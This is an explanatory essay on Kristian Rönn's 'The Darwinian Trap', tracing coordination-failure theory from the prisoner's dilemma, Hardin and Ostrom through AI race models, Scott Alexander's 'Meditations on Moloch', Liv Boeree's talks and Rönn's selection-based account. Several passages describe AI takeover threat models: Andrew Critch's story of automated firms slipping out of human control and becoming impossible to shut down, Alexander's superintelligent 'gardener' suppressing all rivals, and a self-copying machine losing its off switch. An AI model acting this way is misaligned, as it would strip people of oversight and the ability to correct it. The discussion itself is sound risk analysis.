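# Kristian Rönn's "The Darwinian Trap" and the Moloch Tradition of Coordination Failure

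## How individually sensible choices can harm everyone: the game theory before 2014

The Swedish entrepreneur Kristian Rönn argues in his book *The Darwinian Trap* (September 2024) that arms races, pollution, bad science and the race to build advanced AI are all caused by selection pressures that reward harmful behaviour. A selection pressure is a feature of an environment that makes some behaviours survive and spread more than others. Rönn calls one that rewards harmful behaviour a Darwinian demon.

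Most of the reasoning behind this claim is older than the book and comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations where each person's outcome depends on what others do. Well before 2014, economists, biologists and political scientists knew that people who each act sensibly can together ruin something they all value. They disagreed about how often this happens and how people escape it.

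### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard example takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question in separate rooms. Each can shorten his own sentence by informing on the other. Without the story, two players choose at the same time between cooperation, which means doing what is best for the group if everyone does it, and defection, which means breaking ranks for private gain. A player's points depend on both choices:

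| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Player defects** | 5 | 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 instead of 0. Defecting earns more in both cases, and the other player can reason the same way. So both defect and get 1 each, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both cooperated.

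A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player can raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. One player cooperating while the other defects is not an equilibrium either, since the cooperator can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, because a player who switches alone drops from 1 to 0.

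Talking beforehand does not help, because a promise does not change the payoffs. A penalty can help: if defectors lost more than 2 points, cooperating would be the better choice whatever the other player did. Repetition can also help, because players who expect to meet again can make their later cooperation depend on whether the other player cooperates now.

Other games have more than one equilibrium. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two friends who like different coffee shops but would each rather meet than go to their favourite alone. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium, and the friends only have to settle on one. Much of the recent argument about AI races is over which of these two games the racers are in.

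### Defection without anyone choosing it

Evolutionary game theory drops the assumption that players calculate. It can model a large population in which everyone has a fixed strategy and meets partners at random. Strategies with higher payoffs become more common, because offspring inherit them or because onlookers imitate successful players.

Let *x* be the share of cooperators. A cooperator earns 3 against another cooperator and 0 against a defector, for an average of 3*x*. A defector earns 5 against a cooperator and 1 against another defector, for an average of 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 4*x* + 1. Defectors therefore average *x* + 1 more than cooperators, which is always positive. As a result, a few defectors will spread through a population of cooperators, and a few cooperators introduced among defectors will die out.

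When a share *x* of the population cooperates, the average payoff is 1 + 3*x* − *x*². It falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 2.25 when half do, 1.29 when one in ten does, and 1 when no one does. Defectors' payoffs fall too, from nearly 5 each for the first to 1 each for the last. This decline doesn't slow the spread of defection, which depends only on who earns more at the moment.

This result depends heavily on random mixing. If cooperators mostly meet one another, or can recognise and avoid defectors, they can do better than defectors. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak later sorted the ways this can happen into five rules.

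### Hardin's pasture

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) described the same problem with many players. In his example, a herder is deciding whether to add one more animal to a pasture open to all. The herder keeps the whole gain from the animal, which Hardin put at nearly +1. All the herders share the damage from the extra grazing, so this herder bears only a fraction of −1. He and the other herders therefore keep adding animals until the pasture fails.

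Suppose ten herders share the land. Each extra animal brings its owner 1 and does 1.5 of damage, spread evenly among the ten. A herder who adds one animal gains 1 and loses 0.15, but if all ten add one, each gains 1 and loses 1.5. Pollution creates the same problem, except that people put something harmful into the commons instead of taking something useful out.

Hardin's real subject was population growth, and he thought appeals to conscience would be self-defeating. His argument, like Rönn's more than half a century later, was based on selection. If some people have fewer children for the common good and others do not, the next generation will come mostly from the others.

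His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", meaning rules, backed by penalties, that most of the people affected accept because the rules bind everyone. Hardin saw no reason to rely on conscience to prevent overgrazing, just as society does not rely on it to prevent bank robbery. In the example above, a charge of 0.9 on each extra animal would turn the owner's profit of 0.85 into a small loss. This arithmetic is correct, but it does not settle who would set the charge, count the animals or pay for the counting.

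### Ostrom's fishers and villagers

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1990) took up those questions in *Governing the Commons*. She accepted that Hardin's trap exists, but she found many real communities that had changed the rules of their own game, which Hardin's herders cannot do.

About 100 fishers work the inshore waters of Alanya in Turkey. In the early 1970s they fought over the best spots, sometimes violently. After more than a decade of trial and error, they had a rota. Each September the licensed fishers draw lots for named sites, which are far enough apart that a net at one does not block the fish at the next. Every boat moves one site east each day from September to January, and one site west each day from January to May, so everyone gets a turn at the good sites. The rota needs no inspectors because whoever has a rich site on a given day will be there early and notice an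 intruder. The fishers have dealt with the few infractions at the local coffeehouse.

Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, has held its high pastures in common for centuries. A rule from 1517 allows each villager to send up only as many cows as he can feed through the winter, and the official who fines offenders keeps half of each fine. Cheating is hard to hide because the herdsmen already count the cows to work out each family's share of the cheese.

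From these and other long-lived cases Ostrom drew eight "design principles":

- The limits of the resource are clear, and so is the list of people who may use it.
- Rules on use fit local conditions and the labour, materials or money that users must contribute.
- Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
- Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties depend on the seriousness and circumstances of the offence, and usually start small.
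- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments do not contest the users' right to organise.
- In large systems, small groups sit inside bigger ones, each with its own tasks.

Ostrom called the list speculative and did not claim that every item was necessary. The items on monitoring and penalties surprised her most. Theorists had expected nobody to police the neighbours, because one person makes the effort and everyone shares the benefit. In her cases, the rules often made monitoring easy, as in Alanya. By monitoring, people also learned whether others were complying, which they needed to know before they would keep complying themselves. The systems could also withstand breaches. In one Japanese village during the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone was breaking the rules by taking wood from the common forest at night. Witnesses kept quiet because they thought the hardship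 was temporary, and the commons survived.

Hardin's two favoured solutions, state control and private ownership, have a mixed record. In *Revisiting the Commons* (1999), Ostrom, Burger and colleagues cite a comparison of grasslands in Russia, China and Mongolia. About three quarters of the pasture had degraded in Russia, which used state collectives, and more than a third had degraded in China, where the government had tried collectives and then individual plots. In Mongolia, where herders still moved between seasonal pastures as a group, one tenth had degraded. The countries also differ in ways other than their property rules, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it counts against the view that only state control or private ownership can save a commons.

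How far does any of this apply to great powers or AI companies? Ostrom kept to small cases on purpose. Each resource lay within one country, and between 50 and 15,000 people depended heavily on it. Ostrom and colleagues later gave six reasons why a global commons is harder:

- Larger numbers make rules harder to agree and enforce.
- Cultural and economic differences make shared interests harder to find.
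- Global resources affect one another in complicated ways.
- Conditions change too fast for people to learn by doing.
- Treaties need the assent of each government, so any government can hold out for privileges.
- There is only one globe, so nobody can move elsewhere after a mistake.

Rivals in a technology race can also hide their work, and the winner may not need the others' goodwill afterwards, so they may lack the long shared future that made a good reputation valuable in Törbel. Small penalties for a first offence suit a pasture because grass grows back, but Ostrom also described one case where a single breach could do great harm. During a severe drought in the Japanese village of Shiwa, the temptation to break the dikes was so strong that all the adult men patrolled them together every night. A race in which one defection could be catastrophic looks more like Shiwa than Törbel, but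 such patrols are much harder to arrange between states.

### The first model of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the first formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

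A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners when *μ* is small.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Suppose all the teams choose the same *s* and one of them lowers it by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and then the change only adds *ε* to the chance of disaster, an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The expected gain equals the expected loss when *s* = *μ*/(*en*). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

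Armstrong and colleagues then solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

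More enmity between teams raises the danger, and adding teams usually does too. But if skill matters enough and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams lower the risk slightly, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win a race with more competitors.

Surprisingly, risk rises from left to right in every row, at least before rounding. A team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, what matters is the leader's margin over the runner-up, *Δ*. The runner-up can overtake only by setting its safety lower than the leader's by more than *Δ*, and it gains from doing so only if the leader's safety is above *Δ*/*e*. At full enmity, a leader who is ahead by 0.3 can set its safety no higher than 0.3 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Ignorance is always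 the safest condition in the model, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and there is little return to skill.

The teams in this model choose once, all at the same time, so they cannot see a rival slow down and then do the same.

### What later race models changed

Some of the 2013 results have held up. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry among more firms moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last. Falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development, much as weak teams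 gamble in the 2013 model.

The bigger change is in which game the racers are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It then disputes the payoffs, arguing that winning may be worth less than advocates think and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

Roussel and colleagues build a similar objection into a model of two states that either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Their model allows a disaster to be far worse than losing, whereas in the 2013 model a rival's victory could be just as bad. When the two states are nearly level and fear losing more than catastrophe, both race. If catastrophe would be worse, the game can turn into the coffee-shop problem, in which each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so. If it would be bad enough,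 both pause regardless. Two of the authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, yet Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a stable pause currently looks limited.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The outcome depends on the danger of racing, expressed as a single "effective hazard", the rate *α* at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and the rate *β* at which its rival's progress lowers them.

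If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these thresholds, both are equilibria. In one such case, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9. Both firms would earn more if they kept pace with safety. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, and resumes racing once the rival catches up, earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Each firm therefore races if it expects the other to race.

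The lower threshold is also the point at which the firms start to prefer joint restraint to joint racing. Below it, they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. They race because racing is more profitable for both, and the harm falls on people whose losses do not reduce the firms' profits. Above it, the firms can hold back together if they can coordinate.

That holds only while the firms can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also model firms that can hide new systems for a fixed time before release. The longer this delay, the bigger the lead a firm can build by cheating before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of hazard, a long enough delay returns the firms to a prisoner's dilemma, where they can't sustain restraint even though both would earn more from it.

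Secrecy is therefore dangerous in this model, whereas ignorance was safest in the 2013 one. The two results are compatible. If teams choose only once, information about a rival can only show them how close the race is, but if they can respond to each other, it also lets each make its own restraint depend on the other's. Companies and states do respond to each other, so the 2026 result is probably the better guide for them. Its weakness is that, when systems are hidden, restraint depends on a threat to race forever after any breach the rival detects. Ostrom reported that she had never come across a community that behaved like that.

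## Moloch in Scott Alexander's essay and Liv Boeree's talks, 2014 to 2023

*Meditations on Moloch* spread these ideas further outside economics than any other work. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander posted the essay on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 30 July 2014. Rönn read it that year, though he later chose a different name for the problem. Alexander took his title from the second part of *Howl*, where the poet Allen Ginsberg blames the prisons, smokestacks and asylums of modern life on Moloch, a god to whom ancient worshippers sacrificed their children. Alexander asked who keeps these things going if almost everyone dislikes them.

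Alexander argues that people respond to incentives no one designed and together produce a result no one wanted. He used the demon Moloch as a metaphor because he thought that describing a system as if it had a will helps people notice that it has none.

Alexander's first illustration is a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill any person who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. All the citizens hate the system, but anyone who stops alone will die. The blogger Artir argued in Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, written around the end of 2015, that a family could agree over dinner to ignore the rules, then tell their friends, until the system collapsed. That could work because universal refusal is also a Nash equilibrium, so people need only trust one another to stop. It would not work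 in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by breaking the agreement.

### Fourteen examples and one rule

Alexander gives fourteen examples. Countries buy weapons because their neighbours do, and end up no safer. Garment makers who would like to raise wages can't do so without losing customers to cheaper rivals. Parents take second jobs to bid for houses in good school districts, and get the same houses they would have had if nobody had taken a second job.

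Two of the examples are already evolutionary. In one, rats reach an empty island and live well enough to make art. Their numbers grow until the island can't feed any more of them. A sect that gives up art to spend more time looking for food then loses slightly fewer members in each generation, and eventually no rat makes art. In the other, a cell in a body puts its resources into copying itself. Its descendants crowd out the cooperative cells until the body dies, which kills the descendants too.

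Alexander concludes from these cases that whenever competitors are all trying to get more of one thing, someone will find a way to do it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who make the trade prosper, and the others copy them or disappear. Once everyone has made the trade, nobody is ahead any more and the sacrificed value is gone. This continues until they have nothing left to trade away.

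Artir objects that cancer is only a copying error, and that a cell able to foresee the body's death would keep cooperating. But a cell line that divides faster becomes more common through selection, with or without foresight, just as defectors spread through a randomly mixing population. Artir is more convincing when he says that markets differ from evolution because people can see a disaster coming and change course.

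Artir also points out that in several of the examples, somebody wants the outcome. Companies that receive government subsidies are glad to have them, and some sweatshop owners may simply not care about their workers. The people who profit are not trapped, and better coordination among them would change nothing. Fudenberg and Koh's model similarly distinguishes firms that would both prefer restraint from firms that race because they benefit from racing. Artir also cites studies that found no race among jurisdictions to cut air pollution rules, though he allows that there is some evidence of one in labour protection.

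A commenter on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, made a different objection, that competition created our values in the first place. He argued that the rats would have taken up art to attract mates. Another commenter replied that people can owe their values to competition and still want to protect them from it. The reply is right, but the rule still leaves out competition's role in creating values.

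### A thousand fish farms

Alexander's most detailed example comes from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he wrote around 2012 and reposted on Slate Star Codex in 2017. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. The waste from one farm lowers every farm's earnings by $1, so if all of them pollute, none makes any money. A filter that stops a farm's waste costs $300 a month.

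If *k* farms run no filter, each of them earns 1,000 − *k* dollars, and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k*.

| Farms without a filter | Each farm with a filter earns | Each farm without one earns | The whole lake earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – | $700,000 |
| 1 | $699 | $999 | $699,300 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 | $490,000 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 | $420,000 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 | $0 |

A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he gains $299 however many others have done the same. His neighbours lose $999 between them. In Alexander's story, a farmer called Steve switches off his filter first and earns $999, and the others follow when they see his profits. Once more than 300 have switched off their filters, even the polluters earn less than the $700 everybody earned at the start, but each would still lose $299 by switching his filter back on.

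Steve then proposes a pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who earns $999 while the signers earn $699, and the pact collapses. In Alexander's solution, Steve declares himself king of the lake and threatens anyone who does not use a filter.

Artir thinks Alexander assumes too much selfishness, because people often cooperate in prisoner's dilemma experiments, even when the players are real prisoners, and most dealings in life repeat. He suggests that it would be enough to assume people are 95% selfish instead of 100%, but on this lake it would not be. If a farmer counts each dollar his neighbours lose as five cents of his own, their $999 loss counts as about $50 to him, which is less than the $299 he gains by turning off his filter. He would keep the filter on only if he counted each dollar they lost as about 30 cents or more.

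Artir also proposes a contract that takes effect only if all thousand farmers sign, with a court to fine anyone who breaks it. A farmer who signs gets $700, and one who refuses gets nothing because the lake fails. The all-or-nothing clause is weak because, if Mike refuses, the other 999 can still sign a contract without him and earn $699 each instead of nothing. Any group of more than 300 farms gains by running filters, even while the rest pollute. So if Mike expects the others to go ahead without him, he should hold out. Artir considers a holdout who demands payment, and observes that the payments would only redistribute the lake's $700,000. A court would have to decide whether the holdout had a right to pollute.

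Both solutions therefore need an enforcer. Alexander says that government consists of agreements plus a way to enforce them, and that guilds, friendships and religions can supply both. Artir had offered the fishers of Port Lameron as an example of self-government, and a reader noted that they defend their waters against outsiders.

Another LessWrong commenter complained that the essay leaves its readers unaware that a whole profession studies such problems. Economists call the $999 of harm to the neighbours an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a decision. They call the clean water a public good because everyone enjoys it whether or not they paid for it. A corrective tax of more than $299 a month on unfiltered farms would make every farmer run his filter. The commenter added that economists treat the fish story as an argument for private ownership, which works in real fisheries.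 Alexander had anticipated this and chose fish farming because waste drifts across property lines, so dividing up the lake doesn't help. But a single owner of the whole lake would run all the filters, since each one costs $300 and saves $1,000.

The commenter is right that the fish farm contains nothing new to an economist. In the same discussion, a defender of the essay replied that its mythical style had moved people to act, which dry theory seldom does. The economist's remedy of a corrective tax also has a limit that matters to Alexander's larger argument, because it needs someone with the power to collect the tax, and nobody has that power over rival states.

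### Four restraints, and why technology weakens them

If nothing counteracted the rule, people would already be living at subsistence level. Alexander names four things that have prevented this and expects technology to undermine each.

The first is spare resources. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the animals that find it feast until their descendants have multiplied and eaten it all. Alexander thinks humanity is enjoying a similar windfall, because industry has grown faster than population. But a digital mind could copy itself whenever it had the hardware, and the copies would soon use up any surplus.

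Physical limits also restrain harmful competition. A slave owner who gives his slaves no food or sleep gets less work out of them, so cruelty eventually stops being profitable. Drugs, tracking devices and machines that never tire weaken these limits.

The third restraint is that many competitions reward people for serving human values. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to please its customers and offer terms that workers will accept. This protection is fragile. If the plantation finds a poison that raises yields and that customers can't detect, it no longer has a competitive reason to protect their health. The same happens to workers' welfare if a robot can pick coffee more cheaply. Alexander expects machines to replace people at all levels of ability, which would leave most people with no useful work to offer and little money to spend. Democracy depends on a similar link between winning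 votes and governing well, which better propaganda weakens.

That leaves coordination, which the internet makes easier. But the internet also supports markets that no government can trace or shut down. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would hold most of the power and could ignore any agreement among humans.

Artir answers that digital minds could be restrained from violating other people's rights, as humans are now, and that truth has tended to win over propaganda in the long run. His main complaint is that Alexander mixes problems people know how to solve, such as pollution, with ones they don't. Artir puts superintelligence and copyable minds in the second group and writes that humanity is mostly safe until they arrive. This is a good criticism of Alexander's gloom about ordinary life, but it means Artir concedes Alexander's point about AI.

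### The gardener

Alexander writes that "the opposite of a trap is a garden", meaning a place where one authority sets the rules and removes whatever does not fit them. He takes seriously the case for an absolute monarch, who has already won every competition and so has no reason to sacrifice anything. But the monarch might be a tyrant like Stalin, and even a well-run country would have to compete with foreign armies and economies or lose to them.

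Readers still thought he had been too generous to monarchs. One pointed out that rulers are always competing, because they depend on generals and officials who could replace them. Artir added that the argument works only for a monarch of the whole world.

Alexander ended up close to that position. He wanted a superintelligence that shares human values to act as a gardener for the universe and permanently suppress all competitors. He thought this was feasible because the first AI able to design a better AI might start a cycle of improvement so fast that it would leave every rival far behind. He also wrote that humanity would be "super-doomed" if several competing projects reached that stage at the same time.

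So the remedy depends on one project having a huge lead and its builders knowing how to give the AI the right values. The remedy could also make the race worse. If the winner rules forever, coming second is close to the worst thing that can happen to a team, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cut the most precautions when losing is that bad.

### The phrase "multipolar trap"

The term "multipolar" came to this subject from international relations, where it describes a world with several great powers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, used it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for a future with many powerful AI systems or AI-equipped groups rather than a single dominant one. Alexander drew heavily on that book, and his essay spread the phrase "multipolar trap" for any situation in which competitors must each give up something they all value or lose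 to those who do. This meaning is much wider than Bostrom's, since it applies to rats and suburban parents and requires only two players. In a post titled *Moloch*, one of Bostrom's colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute warmly recommended the essay and wrote that the institute might do research on the idea.

Daniel Schmachtenberger, who helped found the Consilience Project, a publisher of essays on threats to civilisation, made the phrase central to his theory. He and his circle use the term "metacrisis" for the idea that war, ecological collapse and dangerous technology have common underlying causes, and they count multipolar traps among the most important. Some of them hope to replace today's rivalrous "Game A" with a cooperative "Game B". Rönn later made a similar claim, that many apparently separate dangers share one source.

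The AI researcher Andrew Critch returned to Bostrom's subject in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, posted in March 2021. In his main story, competing firms sell software that can do most of a manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies do business faster with one another than with people, and soon they can supply all their own needs. They sell goods so cheaply that regulators, who look for harm to consumers, find no grounds to act. By the time people realise that the companies are no longer working for them, too many people depend on the system for it to be shut down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need and machines do not.

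Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce more does not depend on who takes which step. He compares this pressure to what happens when a group walks to a restaurant. Someone who wanders off soon rejoins the others, and it can be easier to change the whole group's plan than to keep one person away. Correcting or closing one AI company might likewise achieve little, so Critch wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as build AI systems that care about human survival.

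One reader asked how control would be lost, and why a firm's AI would use its resources against its shareholders if it truly serves them. In Critch's story, the systems serve their firms well at first, but they have learned goals that only roughly match what people want, so the story is partly about faulty AI. Competition explains why firms hand over control before they have checked the systems, and why nobody can take it back without falling behind.

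### Boeree's beauty filters

Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player with a background in astrophysics, brought Moloch to a wider audience through videos and interviews. In Hear This Idea's *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, she explains the mechanism with the example of a stadium crowd. A few people at the front stand up to see better, so those behind them have to stand too. Soon everyone is standing, with tired legs and the same view as before, and the stadium is too noisy for them to agree to sit down.

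One of her first films on Moloch covers her best-known example, Instagram filters that subtly improve a person's face. Her photos got more likes when she used one. But after seeing the altered version she no longer liked the original, and she knew that her followers were comparing themselves with a face that did not exist. Other influencers told her they felt the same, but each kept using the filters because rivals did or might.

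Some traps punish people who leave more than others do. In Clearer Thinking's *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), Boeree says that speaking out against the filters won her followers, so the trap was easier to leave than it had looked. She contrasts this with the Cold War, when a government facing a rival's growing nuclear arsenal had little choice but to build its own.

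Uncertainty about rivals makes these traps harder to escape. Boeree imagines an Olympic athlete who thinks each of 30 rivals has a 5% chance of doping. The chance that at least one of them is doping is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, so the athlete can easily conclude that an honest race is impossible. Weak penalties, large prizes and the lack of a referee make the problem worse.

Boeree considers competition healthy when each player's rewards match the good of the whole, as when carmakers compete on safety, and unhealthy when they don't. She calls the healthy kind "win-win", and by March 2023 it appeared alongside Moloch in the Future of Life Institute's *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI*. She would keep competition but change what it rewards, whereas Alexander wanted to end it by putting one "gardener" in charge.

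Boeree told Clearer Thinking that the two ways to do that are to change the rules or to persuade enough players to accept a short-term loss. For a problem as large as clickbait, both seemed "equally impossible" to her. She drew hope from past successes. Governments have banned the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, kept Antarctica for peaceful science since 1959, and cut the world's nuclear weapons from about 60,000 to 13,000. The nuclear case is less encouraging because, by her own estimate, 60,000 weapons could have killed everyone more than ten times over, which means 13,000 could still kill everyone twice.

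She also told Clearer Thinking that Moloch is arguably *the* source of the world's biggest problems. That is too strong, because her examples include ranchers who clear the Amazon and companies that burn cheap fuel, many of whom benefit while other people bear the damage.

The sociologist Mark Carrigan suspects that talking about Moloch helps people avoid the subject of capitalism. In *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...*, a blog post about this silence, he criticises an interview in which the physicist Max Tegmark explained the AI race by saying that Moloch tricks people into it. Carrigan found it odd that Tegmark used folklore instead of political economy, and thought he was treating Moloch as a real force. The criticism fits Alexander and Boeree less well. Alexander discusses capitalism at length but argues that it is only part of the problem, and arms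 races between states support his view. Boeree told Clearer Thinking that capitalism has a "fatal flaw", because it reduces everything to profit and leaves out the damage. Still, blaming a demon makes it easy to forget who owns the companies and profits from them.

### Asking AI leaders to compete on safety

In October 2023 Boeree applied the idea to AI in a TED talk, *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*. She had watched OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta join a race that once had only one serious company, DeepMind. Each new entrant gave the others a reason to put more into speed and less into safety. She blamed the competition rather than the chief executives, but she asked the executives to change it by competing over who had the best security standards and did the most safety research. She mentioned Anthropic's scaling policy, a public commitment to add safeguards as its models become more capable,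 as a step in that direction.

She posted the talk on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, as *TED talk on Moloch and AI*. A commenter who works on AI alignment and game theory praised nearly all of it but disputed this appeal. Willing leaders might change nothing, the commenter wrote, because a chief executive who slowed down could lose the job. The commenter thought it mattered more how much restraint leaders could show without being penalized, so the task was to reduce the penalty until companies could compete on safety.

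Boeree's own examples support the commenter. She lost little by giving up beauty filters and even gained followers, whereas a Cold War government would have risked more by giving up its missiles. If the AI race resembles the coffee-shop problem, willing leaders matter because a public commitment can help create the missing trust. If it is a prisoner's dilemma, leaders also need rules that bind their rivals.

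## What Rönn changes in the diagnosis: natural selection as the cause

Rönn acknowledges his debt to Alexander. After reading *Meditations on Moloch* in 2014, he began to see the same pattern behind climate change, arms races and fake news. Later that year he founded Normative, whose software calculates companies' carbon emissions. He wanted accounts to include things that people value but profit figures leave out.

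Rönn wanted a more descriptive name for the problem than "Moloch", one that pointed to natural selection. But in The Jim Rutt Show's *Kristian Rönn on Darwinian Traps and How to Escape Them*, he said that since Boeree's TED talk he would probably use "Moloch" if he were writing the book again, because he saw no use in having several names for one idea.

The evolutionary emphasis was also already in Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch*, according to *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, a LessWrong post. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, two players do badly once and both survive, whereas under Alexander's rule, competitors who refuse to sacrifice their other values for an advantage die out. This is selection, and it fits his examples of rats, sweatshops and cancer cells better than a one-off game does. The post concedes that no single model fits all his examples,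 but its reading of the essay is convincing.

Writing about Moloch already drew on evolution before Rönn. He made evolution the root cause of the dangers he discusses, asked how cooperation ever wins, and suggested that life on Earth may have survived by luck. When a reader of his online summary wrote that many of the concepts were already well known and that the remedies might be the newest part, Rönn agreed.

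### What gets copied

Rönn states three conditions for natural selection in *Darwinian Traps and Existential Risks*, the first part of that summary. Members of a population must differ (variation), some differences must help them survive (selection), and the helpful traits must persist (retention). Social media platforms, for example, differ in their features. When one introduces endless scrolling or a feed that promotes outrage, its users stay longer, and its rivals have to adopt the same feature to keep up, so it becomes standard across the industry.

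Bad science can spread in the same way. In Clearer Thinking's *Darwinian Demons* (2025), host Spencer Greenberg pointed out that supervisors pass research methods on to their students, and that journals and universities decide who stays in the field. Rönn added Goodhart's law, the observation that people find ways to game any widely used measure of success. Suppose a researcher tests 20 false ideas at the usual 5% threshold. The chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A researcher who publishes only that result gets a paper with little work, and if grants depend on publications, careful colleagues have to compete with researchers who do this.

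In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky denied that companies evolve. He relied on Price's equation, which in its simplest form sets the change in a trait's average equal to the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, if half the population cooperates, cooperators average 1.5 points and defectors 3. If points determine numbers of offspring and every child copies its parent, the share of cooperators falls from 50% to 33% in one generation, and eventually to zero. If instead only half the children copy their parents and the rest toss a coin, the share falls to 42% in the first generation and settles at about 34%.

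Yudkowsky thought companies copy themselves too inaccurately for selection to build up much. A spin-off may have little in common with its parent, since much of a company's character comes from executives who can't be duplicated. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters. Even so, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and companies have had perhaps ten. Bankruptcy weeds out bad companies, but Yudkowsky attributed the complex features of companies to human intelligence.

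When Greenberg asked what was being copied, Rönn answered that it was strategies and laws. Companies copied pay-per-click advertising because it made money for others, and countries everywhere came to recognise corporations as legal persons. Commenters had already replied similarly to Yudkowsky. One noted that companies copy one another's ideas without reproducing. Another noted that a single step of selection can be enough for a disaster, since a self-copying machine that lost its off switch would multiply without evolving anything complex.

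This is a good enough answer for Rönn's purposes. Yudkowsky was explaining where complex designs come from, and skipping a safety test doesn't require one. But Rönn also stresses that natural selection acts only on what helps now, so a species can evolve towards its own extinction. Artir's objection applies there, since people can look ahead, but looking ahead is not always enough. Rönn observed that the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement comparing the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and then carried on. They race because a company that paused would lose investors and staff, an incentive the older game theory already explained.

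### Harm to others and harm to oneself

The first part of Rönn's summary defines a Darwinian demon as a selection pressure towards short-sighted behaviour that does widespread harm over time. The second part, *The Fragility of Life Hypothesis and the Evolution of Cooperation*, instead describes it as a pressure to harm others for personal gain.

Greenberg objected that these are different things. A predator harms its prey, but as long as it doesn't wipe them out, its own kind may do well indefinitely. Rönn agreed, then turned to predators that hunt so well that they eat all their prey and starve. That is a different case. Several of his examples come apart in the same way:

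| Example | Who bears the harm | Would those responsible gain if they all held back? |
|---|---|---|
| Predator with a lasting supply of prey | The prey | No |
| Predator that eats all its prey | The prey, then the predator | Yes |
| Cancer | The body, including the cancer cells | Yes |
| Beauty filters | Followers and influencers | Probably |
| Tax havens | Public services in other countries | No |

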